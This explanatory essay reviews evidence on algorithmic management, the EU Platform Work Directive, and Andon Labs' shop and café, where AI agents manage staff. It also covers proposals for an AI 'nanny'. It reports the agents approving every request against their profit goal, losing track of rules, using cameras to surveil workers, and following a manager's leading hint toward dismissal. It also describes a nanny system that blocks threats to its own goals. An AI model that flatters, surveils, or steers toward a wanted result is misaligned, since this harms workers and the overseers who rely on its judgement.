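Algorithmic management is the use of software to carry out a manager's tasks, such as scheduling nurses' checks and reporting the ones they miss. Many couriers and warehouse pickers already work under software that gives them their next job, times it and records how it went. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, in cleaning, care and translation as well as food delivery, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026). Ordinary employers use such software too. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* cites an October 2026 survey in which 42% of small and mid-sized EU companies reported using AI or algorithmic management.

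Unlike players in the laboratory games, warehouse workers and couriers live under algorithmic management for years and earn their living under it. But it is a poor test of a benevolent system, because the software serves the firm. If a courier is worn out, the cause may be low pay, the pace of work or having no say. The software also manages people only while they work, so it is less like full AI management than a psychiatric ward is, though work takes up much of the week for some couriers. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux who worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses.

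### From the next order to the closed account

*Algorithmic management in the global gig economy* (Chigbu, 2026) reviewed 103 studies and found that platforms manage people mainly by allocating jobs, rating workers, varying prices and bonuses, and cutting off access. Nearly all of this depends on monitoring, and each function can help or hurt workers.

Software that assigns work saves couriers the trouble of finding customers, and it doesn't favour friends as a human dispatcher might. But a platform that pays only for completed orders loses little when too many couriers are working. Gig workers in the United States and a dozen other countries told Human Rights Watch that they spent 30% to 50% of their working hours waiting unpaid for orders.

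A countdown on a scanner or a bonus for finishing ten orders by nine o'clock may set the pace of work. A sensible target can protect people from a supervisor who always wants more, and some people enjoy racing the clock. Others take risks to keep up. Some workers told Human Rights Watch that bonuses and ratings had pushed them to accept unsafe jobs. The organisation also cites a German study in which riders averaged almost one road accident a year, while those in their first year had around five. Those figures don't separate the effect of pressure from the app from the effects of inexperience and bad traffic.

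Location tracking can help a courier whose customer claims the meal never arrived, but it also shows the company every pause. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, found that more than 40% of platform workers complain of intrusive surveillance, limited autonomy and work turned into a game, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

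*Perceived Fairness of Human Managers Compared with Artificial Intelligence in Employee Performance Evaluation* (Qin, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment in which employees considered the AI both fairer and more accurate than the average human manager. The evaluations relied heavily on data, which suits software. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, which reports another field experiment, suggests giving AI feedback to experienced employees and human feedback to novices. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) found that online workers who knew an AI would judge them produced more than those with a human judge, but the quality was lower for the amount they produced.

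Sanctions range from automatic warnings to closing a worker's account. Consistent rules could protect workers from a spiteful supervisor, but an account closed by mistake can cost someone all of their income overnight. A worker can argue with a supervisor, while an app may offer only a help form.

### A survey of 27,242 workers

Most research on how workers fare under these systems has covered gig workers or a single industry. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), a study of Amazon warehouses, notes that little is known about workers' experiences outside the platforms. The broadest evidence on health comes from *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (Müller, Danailova and colleagues, 2026), which analysed telephone interviews with a random sample of 27,242 workers in the EU, Norway and Iceland.

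The interviewers asked workers whether their organisation used digital devices to monitor them, allocate tasks or shifts automatically, or have third parties rate their performance. About 53% reported at least one of these functions and 8% reported all three. Workers also said whether their job had caused or worsened each of five health problems in the past year.

Müller and colleagues then compared workers subject to more of the functions with workers subject to fewer, adjusting for age, gender, education, type of contract, country and sector. They also adjusted for time pressure, abuse from customers, bullying, poor cooperation and lack of autonomy, which are all known stressors. The table gives the increase in the odds of each health problem.

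| Health problem | Workers who reported it | Each extra function | Monitoring alone | Task allocation alone | Rating by third parties alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 38% | 6% | 12% | No clear link | No clear link |
| Stress, depression or anxiety | 28% | 6% | 11% | No clear link | No clear link |
| Muscle, bone or joint problems | 30% | 8% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| Headaches or eyestrain | 36% | 11% | 9% | 8% | 17% |
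| Accidents or injuries | 5% | 7% | 14% | No clear link | No clear link |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so these increases are smaller than they look. For a worker with a 28% chance of stress, depression or anxiety, one extra function would raise the chance to about 29%, and all three to about 32%. By contrast, each extra stressor raised the odds of the same problem by 85%. If the links are causal, algorithmic management adds a small burden for each of a very large number of people.

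The 6–11% figure may understate the harm because it is adjusted for stressors. Software that hurts people does so partly by rushing them and taking away their discretion, and the analysis holds both time pressure and lack of autonomy constant. An earlier analysis by the EU's workplace safety agency linked each step up in the intensity of algorithmic management to 16.5% more health issues, but it used the same survey, so it is not independent confirmation.

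Monitoring was the only function linked to all five problems. If losing decisions caused most of the harm, task allocation, which takes decisions away most directly, should have mattered at least as much. The result, like some psychiatric patients' accounts, suggests that being watched harms people separately from being managed. But monitored jobs may be worse in other ways. The analysis does not measure heavy lifting, and its ten sectors are so broad that a warehouse picker falls in the same one as a hotel manager.

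The questions were also crude. A receptionist whose guests leave online reviews could truthfully report that third parties rate her, even if no algorithm manages her. The interviews date from April and May 2022, before companies could put an AI agent like the café's Mona in charge of staff. The average link with accidents is misleading, because when Müller and colleagues let it vary by country, they found a significant link only in Greece and Sweden.

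Other surveys have found similar results. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review of 39 studies, in which these systems often raised the demands on workers while reducing their autonomy and contact with colleagues. The editorial also cites a survey of 5,141 Nordic workers in which intensive algorithmic management was associated with nearly twice the stress found in workplaces without it. That is a far larger difference than Müller and colleagues found, probably in part because they controlled for the other stressors.

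### Frustrated autonomy and couriers who feel challenged

Ma, Chen and Jing (2026), in *The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health*, examined whether lost autonomy explains the harm. They surveyed 338 full-time employees in China once, asking how strongly algorithms managed them, how much they felt their autonomy was restricted, how much they feared that AI would replace them, and how they felt.

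The study used mediation analysis, which splits the link between two things into the part that runs through a third factor and the part that doesn't. People who perceived more algorithmic management felt worse. About 29% of that link ran through frustrated autonomy alone, 16% through fear of replacement alone, and 10% through both, with frustration increasing the fear. The other 45% ran through neither. Self-determination theory would predict this pattern.

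Much of the result may come from the questionnaire, though. One of the four questions about algorithmic management asks how far algorithms restrict people's room to decide, and the questions on frustrated autonomy ask about much the same experience, so the two scores would rise together whatever the software did. A model with fear of AI first and frustration second fitted the data exactly as well as the reverse, and Ma and colleagues chose between them on theoretical grounds. Their measure of "physical and mental health" consisted of five questions on mood, energy and interest in life, so it didn't cover physical illness. 15% of the respondents were senior managers, who are not the people most often managed by algorithms.

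Another Chinese study, of couriers, had much more positive results. Zha, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and gig workers' workplace wellbeing*, surveyed 389 food delivery workers in Shanghai, Nanjing and Suzhou twice, three weeks apart. Those who reported more algorithmic management were more likely to see it both as a challenge that helped them improve and as a threat. Seeing it as a challenge was associated with higher wellbeing at work, and seeing it as a threat with lower wellbeing. The positive link through challenge was about three and a half times as strong as the negative link through threat (0.226 against −0.065).

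Some people like a job with clear targets, quick feedback and nobody standing over them, so it would be wrong to dismiss the positive link Zha and colleagues found on the grounds that couriers "should" feel exploited. But their questionnaire favours a positive result. One of its statements measuring algorithmic management is that the algorithm provides "substantial informational support", so a courier who agrees is already praising the app. Ma and colleagues measured restriction, while Zha and colleagues partly measured help, which partly explains why the first study found a negative link and the second a positive one.

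The study also left out couriers who had quit. Zha and colleagues collected 571 usable responses in the first round but could match only 389 to the second, partly because some workers had left their jobs. Platform managers helped recruit the participants, though the researchers promised that managers would not see the responses.

Zha and colleagues gave couriers two questionnaires three weeks apart but measured wellbeing only in the second, so the study can't show whether a courier's wellbeing rose, fell or stayed the same under the app. Bowdler and colleagues call for studies that follow workers over time. The ideal study would measure people's wellbeing before the software arrives and keep measuring it for years, including among those who leave.

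In *Algorithmic Management and Gig-Worker Sentiment over Time*, Batu, Alan and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 online texts from gig-worker communities throughout 2025. Negative posts outnumbered both neutral and positive ones, and frustration, anxiety and anger were among the most common emotions. But the posts don't track individuals, and they probably overrepresent unhappy workers, since contented couriers have little reason to write about a dispatch algorithm.

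One-off surveys of perceived algorithmic management can't show whether the management or the poor health came first. Firms may install the software in jobs that were already exhausting, and workers who are unwell or at odds with their employer may notice surveillance more. Müller and colleagues think it unlikely that poor health would affect answers to their questions. That is reasonable for whether software allocates shifts, which is fairly easy for workers to see, but less convincing for whether they are monitored, which had the most consistent link with poor health. Nearly 6% of the sample also could not say whether their workplace used these functions, and others may have been wrong.

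### The Alibaba warehouse

Experiments avoid most of these problems, and the results of the best-known one favour the software. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports a 15-day experiment run with the online retailer Alibaba in one of its Chinese warehouses. Pickers there collect goods from the shelves using lists of about 20 items. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, the researchers randomly assigned half of 50 workers to receive their lists from a manager who seemed to have a say in who got what. The other half scanned a bar code and got a list that seemed to come from an algorithm. An algorithm had in fact set both groups' lists, which were equally difficult.

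Workers in the apparent algorithm group rated the process as fairer by 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations. If ratings were normally distributed, the average worker in that group would rate the process as fairer than about five in six of the others did. The algorithm group also picked 15.56% to 17.86% more efficiently. The effects lasted beyond the first day, and a second field experiment with different workers produced similar results. American participants in online experiments, who only imagined being pickers, also thought the algorithm fairer.

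Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* explains that some pick lists have heavier items or involve more walking, and that pickers worry about how fairly a manager distributes them. They have less reason to suspect software of giving the lighter lists to friends. The biggest productivity gains came from the workers most sensitive to fairness, which supports this explanation.

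Fifty workers is a small sample, but the second experiment makes a fluke unlikely. The effect on welfare is less clear. The pickers earned an hourly wage, so they worked about a sixth faster for the same pay. Feeling fairly treated has some value and may have made their day more pleasant, but fairness ratings and picking speeds don't measure how tired the work left them.

The experiment did not give pickers more control either. Before it began, they took a printed list from a pile on a table. During it, both groups took whatever list they were given. The pickers preferred an algorithmic boss, which could not play favourites, to a human one, but they could reasonably still prefer to have no boss at all.

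The result seems to conflict with the laboratory workers' preference for a human manager to decide who got a job. Perhaps people want a machine to share out chores and a person to judge merit. That doesn't fully explain why the employees thought AI evaluation was fairer than the average manager's, so people's preferences probably also depend on how good the human manager is.

Workers' calm about machine decisions also has a worrying side. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 people did production tasks in a workplace built inside the video game Minecraft, under a human manager, an AI or both. The AI manager gave lower performance ratings and cut wages by 40%, yet workers were no less motivated and felt no less fairly treated. Dong and colleagues attribute this to workers' muted emotional reactions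 to the AI.

A survey that asked these workers only how they felt would have found no problem with the AI, even though they were 40% poorer. A hedonist could say that their muted reaction spared them some distress, but outside a game, a 40% loss of income soon leads to missed rent. Software that makes bad treatment easier to accept would suit a selfish employer, so high fairness scores alone should not reassure anyone.

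### Arguing with a bot

Wikipedia's volunteers did push back against ClueBot, a program Wikipedia introduced in 2010 to remove vandalism automatically. It caught about 70% of vandalism at the time, but it also judged the work of well-meaning contributors and sometimes overruled them. *The rise of the bot boss* (Marquardt Hill, 2026) describes a study, published in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026, in which Nadine Ostern, Jason Thatcher and colleagues analysed weeks of public debate about the program.

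Contributors could not change the program, so they complained to the people who decided what bots could do, who then went back to the developers. The developers refined the rules, limited the bot's authority and created formal ways to challenge its judgments. Error rates fell over time. Thatcher describes the process as a "bot-human-bot negotiation".

This case study covers one program and doesn't measure how the contributors felt. It does show people gaining agency over a system without approving each of its decisions. But they had unusual bargaining power, because Wikipedia depends on volunteers who can stop at any moment and who argue in public. A courier who objects to a dispatch rule may not know whom to ask, and the platform can probably replace them.

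The evidence from paid work is thinner but encouraging. According to Bowdler and colleagues, involving workers in how an employer introduces and uses such software softens its effects more than explaining it to them does. Social Europe reports that in an OECD experiment in three German firms, consulting workers improved the quality of their jobs and kept the gains in productivity. The workers may have felt better because someone had asked them, and they may also have pointed out problems that were then fixed, such as a target nobody could meet.

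### Separating the firm's aim, the pace and the loss of control

Some of the harm here has little to do with software. Couriers earning €4 an hour would still be poor under a human dispatcher or a kinder algorithm. This harm comes from the firm's aims, and employment law can deal with much of it. Those aims also partly determine the pace of work, but a benevolent system could get the pace wrong too, for instance by setting a speed that suits the average worker and exhausts older ones.

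None of these studies isolates the harm of losing control. The surveys compare people whose jobs differ in many ways, and the Alibaba experiment gave neither group a choice. The same warehouse would be a good place to run an experiment that gives one group a choice.

Every picker would first fill in a questionnaire about the lists they prefer, such as those with light items or short walks. Researchers would then randomly assign the pickers to two groups. In one group, the software would offer three lists and let the picker choose. In the other, it would use the questionnaire to choose one of three such lists for the picker. Pay, targets and monitoring would be the same for everyone. Because the second group's software would be designed to follow their preferences, any difference in mood or health between the groups would come mostly from having the choice.

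The software would sometimes guess wrong, and then the second group would also get worse lists. Researchers could check this by occasionally asking those pickers which list they would have taken. They could also randomly give half of each group a slower target to learn whether speed or lack of choice did more harm. The firm's aim is harder to vary, but the software could minimise time in some teams and physical strain in others.

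Such an experiment would have to be much larger and longer than Alibaba's. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation in wellbeing would take about 400 workers in each group, and the experiment should run for many months, since people might get used to having no choice or come to mind it more. It would also test only a small loss of control, because choosing between lists of shampoo and batteries gives workers less control than choosing their hours. A null result would not settle whether people can do without the larger freedom.

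### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted its directive on platform work without waiting for such an experiment. Under the directive, humans must decide whether to close a worker's account. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* reports that workers also gain access to human review of significant decisions and can contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Platforms must also explain their automated systems, and must inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing one.

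The directive addresses the firm's aim mainly through employment status. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the law presumes a worker is an employee when the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Those facts include automated monitoring and decision-making, so a platform that manages its couriers closely through an app creates evidence that it employs them. Employee status can bring sick pay and a minimum wage. For contracts already running on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date.

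Human review should catch errors, but it may do little for workers' sense of control. A reviewer who handles hundreds of cases a day and sees mainly the data the software collected will probably agree with the software most of the time. Consultation is more promising, since it resembles what Wikipedia's contributors had. But Social Europe argues that telling workers about a system shortly before it is installed gives them no real influence, and that unions should be able to bargain over its design.

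EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and nearly all missed the deadline. According to Europinione, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employee status. In late November eight countries, including Germany, had not even published a draft, and the French labour minister had admitted that France would be late. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will weaken existing protections.

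The Czech government had published a draft, and Szabová (2026) expected its key provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027 (*Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*). Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, finds most of the delays unsurprising but is more worried about the Czech case. She sees a serious risk that the government will use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to weaken other labour protections. The European Commission can take late countries to court, which can lead to fines. Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay in adopting an earlier whistleblower directive.

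The directive covers only platform work, so even full compliance would not help an employee in a warehouse like Alibaba's. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that the German government does not currently intend to extend the rules further. The EU's AI Act covers some systems that manage employees, but not software that falls outside its definition of AI. Data protection law limits what firms may do with workers' personal data, but a firm can obey it and still set targets that nobody can reasonably meet. Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president for social rights, hoped the Commission would adopt a proposal for a Quality Jobs Act in early December 2026, with a chapter on algorithmic management in ordinary workplaces.

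## A shop and a café where an AI is the boss

Warehouse software mostly assigns and times tasks, while a human manager still hires people and handles requests for time off. Andon Labs has given AI agents those management duties too. Mona manages the company's Stockholm café, where Kajetan Grzelczak makes the coffee. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, manages Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that opened on 1 April 2026 and sells books, candles and gifts. On 14 August Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee. As far as the company knew, no AI boss had done that before, but people at Andon Labs played a large part in the decision.

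### What the agents run and when people step in

According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. Luna's instructions were to open a shop and make a profit. It also has internet access, a phone, an email account and the shop's security cameras.

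Luna chose the stock, the prices and the opening hours. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna advertised for staff on the job site Indeed and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each. Luna turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. When one applicant remarked that the interviewer's camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face, so at least one person apparently started an interview without knowing that the boss was an AI.

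*On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name on the shop's website, describes dozens of decisions a day that Luna makes without prior human approval, including stock orders and changes to staff schedules. Luna refers problems it can't solve, such as a broken checkout tool, to "the Board", apparently its name for the people at Andon Labs.

Andon Labs is the legal employer of the staff and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", followed by "For now." A separate system continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule. People can then step in through Slack. Petersson has said they would also step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision.

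The café has a similar set-up and a smaller budget of just over $21,000. By mid-May it had sold about $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of the budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*.

During working hours, this arrangement is closer to full AI management than warehouse software is, because one agent sets people's pay, hours and rules and picks their colleagues. The exception is dismissal, where the agent makes recommendations and people decide. The staff also applied for these jobs and can quit.

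### Twenty-six requests for time off

Andon Labs published figures on how Luna and Mona treated their staff. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the two agents approved all 26 requests for time off and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a commentator's account of the research, reports that seven of the requests came at less than 48 hours' notice and left the store closed. The agents paid above the market rate and agreed to pay more when people asked. Luna once offered to send an employee money through the payment app Venmo, although it had no Venmo account.

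Staff had a real say in their schedule, because the rota changed when they asked for a day off. Few shop assistants have this much control. Many lottery winners who keep their jobs use their money to buy similar control over their time.

But neither agent had the staff's welfare as its goal. Luna's instructions were to make a profit, and closing the shop to give someone a day off did not help with that. The agents' kindness probably comes from their training, which rewards models for being agreeable to whoever is writing to them.

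Agreeing to every request can also be bad for the employee who makes it. One employee wanted to work every day in May to save for a car, and Luna approved it. California can require extra pay for a seventh consecutive day, and accounts differ on whether Luna broke the state's labour law or only came close. Luna later wrote that it had been "optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one."

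On the desire theory, the employee got what he or she wanted, and refusing would have been paternalistic. Still, a human manager who cared about the employee might have asked how much the car cost, or offered longer shifts with a day off each week. Laws on rest days also protect colleagues who would rather not work all month but fear looking lazy next to someone who does.

### Cameras, pay and lost requests

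Luna excused late arrivals, but it also watched its staff closely. According to Success, a business magazine, Luna reviewed security footage, noticed an employee looking at a phone during a quiet hour and updated the employee handbook. Most human managers would not have been watching. In the European survey on algorithmic management, monitoring had the most consistent link with poor health, so Luna's leniency about lateness may not make up for its surveillance.

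Success also reports that Luna paid the women it hired $2 an hour less than the man, so they lost money whether or not they knew about the gap. With so few employees, the gap could reflect experience or chance. It could also result from the agents' generosity, because a boss that gives a raise to anyone who asks will pay more to people who ask. If the man asked and the women didn't, that alone would produce the gap.

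Mona's approvals seem to have been worth less than the figures suggest. Grzelczak complained that Mona forgot his holiday requests, which is consistent with the figures if Mona approved the requests and then lost the record. An approved day off is less useful to a barista who has to remind the manager about it. Luna once failed to arrange any staff for the shop's opening, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*.

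The baristas corrected many of the mistakes themselves. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the café's first weeks, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It then tried to deal with tomatoes going off by ordering 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame".

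### Seventeen late shifts out of 23

The employee whom Andon Labs dismissed had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* explains that under Luna's handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness after that to fewer hours or dismissal. But the handbook had dropped out of the text Luna was working with, and Luna excused one late arrival after another. Once, the employee wrote to say they would arrive at 10:45. Luna replied "no problem at all" and told them not to speed, and they clocked in at 11:08. On a Sunday, working alone, the same person opened the shop 68 minutes late.

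Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed. The employee had also bought personal snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

Eventually Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning, because there was "no prior formal step on file". The company then told Luna that formal conversations had already taken place. According to TechFeed, these included a written warning.

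Profile's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, a Russian retelling of Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers* (2026) in TIME magazine, reports that a manager at Andon Labs brought up an employee's constant lateness, said something seemed to go wrong on every shift, and asked Luna to consider whether the shop was the right place for them. Petersson admitted that this was a leading question. Luna then recommended letting the employee go, and offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. It advised that a human should tell the employee in conversation. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

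Luna's logs, which Andon Labs published in its August post, "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire", show that Luna had not warned the employee and that the earlier warnings came from people. In contrast, Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describes Luna giving "escalating warnings and additional training", and Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* also says that Luna issued repeated warnings.

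The employee therefore got opposite messages from two sets of bosses. People at Andon Labs held formal talks about lateness, while Luna, which ran the shop day to day, kept replying that lateness was fine. Seventeen late shifts is a lot, and Petersson is probably right that a human boss would have acted much sooner, so the outcome seems fair. The process is less reassuring because, although a human made the final decision, as EU law will require when a platform closes a courier's account, the company that reviewed Luna's recommendation had just steered Luna towards it. A review like that will not catch many mistakes, and it lets an employer blame software for a decision that people wanted.

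Andon Labs replayed the case three times with each of seven other models to see whether they would have acted differently. It did the same with the hiring decision. The applicant had several weak points, including frequent job changes, which the models treated as broad experience. TechFeed reports the results.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Dismiss the late employee? | Four of the seven models recommended it all three times; OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did |
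| Hire the new applicant? | Yes in all 21 replays |
| The same, after a reminder of what the dismissed employee had done | 18 of 21 replays recommended checking references first |
| The same, after nobody could reach the referees | 17 of 21 replays recommended hiring anyway |

The more capable models recommended dismissal more consistently. In a later test, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with a reputation for flattering its users, recommended it in only 20% of runs. But if the replays included the manager's leading question, they partly measure how readily a model follows a hint.

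In the real shop, Luna gave the applicant a paid trial shift and recommended hiring them without having reached any referees. Andon Labs then added a requirement for at least one reference. The applicant had already worked the shift, but did not get the job because of this requirement.

### What the staff say

Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) interviewed a part-time employee who had worked at the shop since it opened. He called the work "the easiest job I've ever had" and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". His colleague's dismissal had not unsettled him, because the colleague had been unreliable and strange to work with. He was more worried that Luna was not making the shop any money.

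Felix Carson, whom TIME interviewed, was much less happy. According to Profile, he agreed that Luna was lenient and that a human would probably have fired his colleague sooner, but he found working for an AI repugnant and said he was there because he needed the job. He said that being able to build something does not mean people should, and he hoped AI managers would not spread.

Luna had hired three people before the dismissal, so these two could be the same man talking to different reporters. The accounts are compatible, since someone can have an easy job and hate what it represents. A survey that asked only about mood at work might miss the hatred. Carson's need for the money also weakens the idea that the staff freely chose an AI boss. He applied and can leave, but he would lose his income.

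Nobody seems to have measured the welfare of the staff in either business. Andon Labs counts days off, late arrivals and dollars. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the café in its monitor of AI incidents. The entry, *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), mentions employee wellbeing, but its text is AI-generated and contradicts itself, reporting both that no direct harm has occurred and that the café has led to violations of labour rights. A questionnaire would be easy to write, but with three or four employees it could not be anonymous, and they would know that their employer's research depended on their answers.

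Guaranteed pay is probably the biggest limit on how far these results apply elsewhere. Staff can laugh about 120 eggs when they know they will be paid even if the shop sells nothing, but employees of an ordinary café that was running out of money would be looking for other work. The researchers also monitor every interaction, which protects the staff from the worst mistakes but means more people are watching them.

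### Leniency when the manager loses track of its rules

Leniency clearly helped the people who used it, at least at first, but it also burdened others. When someone is late three times out of four, their coworkers have to deal with the customers, and a shop that loses money can't keep employing people. Andon Market's balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. Andon Labs partly blames soft management. But rent alone was $37,500 over those five months, so if it was paid from the same account, the late openings can explain only a small part of the loss.

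A lenient boss with a good memory would be easier to live with than Luna. In Schulz's retirement home, residents who only knew when visitors would come did about as well as those who chose the times, which suggests that predictability matters a good deal. Luna's staff had freedom but little predictability. Nobody applied the rules, but they still existed, and anybody at Andon Labs could ask Luna to look them up. A worker who reads "no problem at all" can't tell whether that will still hold once Luna has checked the rules.

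Luna's tone with the dismissed employee changed quickly. After Andon Labs had approved the dismissal, the employee, who was still working shifts, messaged Luna to say they were heading out for a moment. Luna's reply began "STOP, please do not leave". It then checked the front-door camera, recorded that the shop was empty, and noted that the incident supported the decision to dismiss the employee. A manager who was strict from the first day might have been unpleasant, but the employee would have known what to expect, and might have started coming on time and kept the job.

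People also have to supervise the AI manager. Andon Labs finds that its agents follow direct instructions well but seldom act on their own initiative or on decisions they made weeks earlier. In the shop, the company supplied the missing initiative, while in the café much of that work fell to the baristas. Self-determination theory could predict that this work improves or worsens their well-being. They may feel competent when they catch the boss's mistakes, and they may enjoy the Hall of Shame. They may also tire of supervising their boss while employed as baristas, particularly when it messages them at night and asks them to pay for supplies.

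Better memory and a goal that included the staff's welfare would fix nearly all these problems. Carson's objection would remain, since he already granted that Luna was lenient. He is one person, but his is the clearest complaint in either business about having an AI boss at all.

An AI manager's leniency also depends on the model it runs on. Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 when it recommended the dismissal. In July, on Claude Fable 5, it told an employee who was running half an hour late "no stress, get here safe". The employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged "no issue". That change of model made no difference to the staff, but another might. In Andon Labs' tests of conflicts between the interests of staff and business, GLM 5.2 sided with employees 63% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74% of the time.

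Petersson told TIME that developers are increasingly training models to be more ruthless and to pursue goals, and that if such models can also dismiss people, "maybe this is a future humans don't want to live in". Andon Labs could put a stricter model in charge of the shop in an afternoon. The staff would have no say in the change, and might not notice it until they asked for a day off and the new model treated the request more strictly.

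## Proposals for an AI guardian that knows what is good for people

Felix Carson would probably still dislike having an AI boss if Luna never lost track of a rule and its only goal were its staff's welfare. Several writers have imagined a far larger system like that, which looks after everyone and is nearly always right. Nobody has built one, so the evidence is mostly thought experiments, plus some data on how people use today's chatbots. The thought experiments are useful because they leave out the bad aims and errors that complicate every real case, so any remaining problem must come from people being watched or not being in charge.

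### A nanny with a 200-year contract

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made one of the most detailed proposals. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he argued that technology was making it easier for small groups to do enormous damage, that governments were too slow to stop them, and that nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably stay friendly. He suggested first building a more limited system to keep people safe while they worked out what to do next. His academic article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) considered a nanny that would delay the "Singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, temporarily or permanently.

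Goertzel imagines an AI nanny as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and would control a huge number of robots, as well as the world's building automation and self-driving cars. Its preset goals would include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of food, water and housing, and it would prevent any technology that threatened its ability to do this. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals and against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to give up control within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary.

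Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves once the children have grown up. But his goals for the system include handing control to a more intelligent AI, so people would not necessarily be in charge afterwards either. The system's inhibition against actions that a strong majority would oppose also doesn't protect minorities. On a ward where most patients sleep better with a camera, it would not help a woman who drags her mattress into the bathroom to avoid being watched.

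According to the Alignment Forum's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that making such a system safe would require solving most or all of the problems involved in making a fully friendly superintelligence. If so, building a nanny AI would save little work. Goertzel replies that it's much easier to build a system that stays roughly as it is than one that keeps its goals while radically improving itself. He admits that specifying the goals precisely is a tough problem with no perfect solution, but says the proposal should be compared with the alternatives.

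### Prosperity without choice

Goertzel's nanny mainly prevents disasters and supplies goods, and might leave people to run their private lives. In *Reconceiving 'Wellbeing' in AI Governance* (2023), the philosopher Theodore Scaltsas imagines an AI that goes further. It works out what is good for every member of society and decides for them, and people then pursue what it has decided. If its designers do their job well, everyone gets health care, education, work and housing.

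Scaltsas calls this "social prosperity" and denies that it is wellbeing. He thinks most of us still accept Aristotle's view that a good life consists partly in choosing one's own actions. On that view, a system that chooses for people can't give them a good life. His objection is largely a matter of definition. A hedonist would say that these people have wellbeing if they are happy, and that Scaltsas has made choosing one's own actions part of the meaning of wellbeing when it is only one of the usual causes.

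He asks whether prosperity could justify giving up a life of one's own choosing, and whether people will get to decide this democratically. Even a fair vote would bind people who voted against the outcome and children not yet born.

### What survives of Mill's case

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against such arrangements in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and never merely for the adult's own good. Much of his argument rests on the claim that an ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and cares more about how her life goes. He thought officials who interfered in her private life would probably do it wrongly and in the wrong place.

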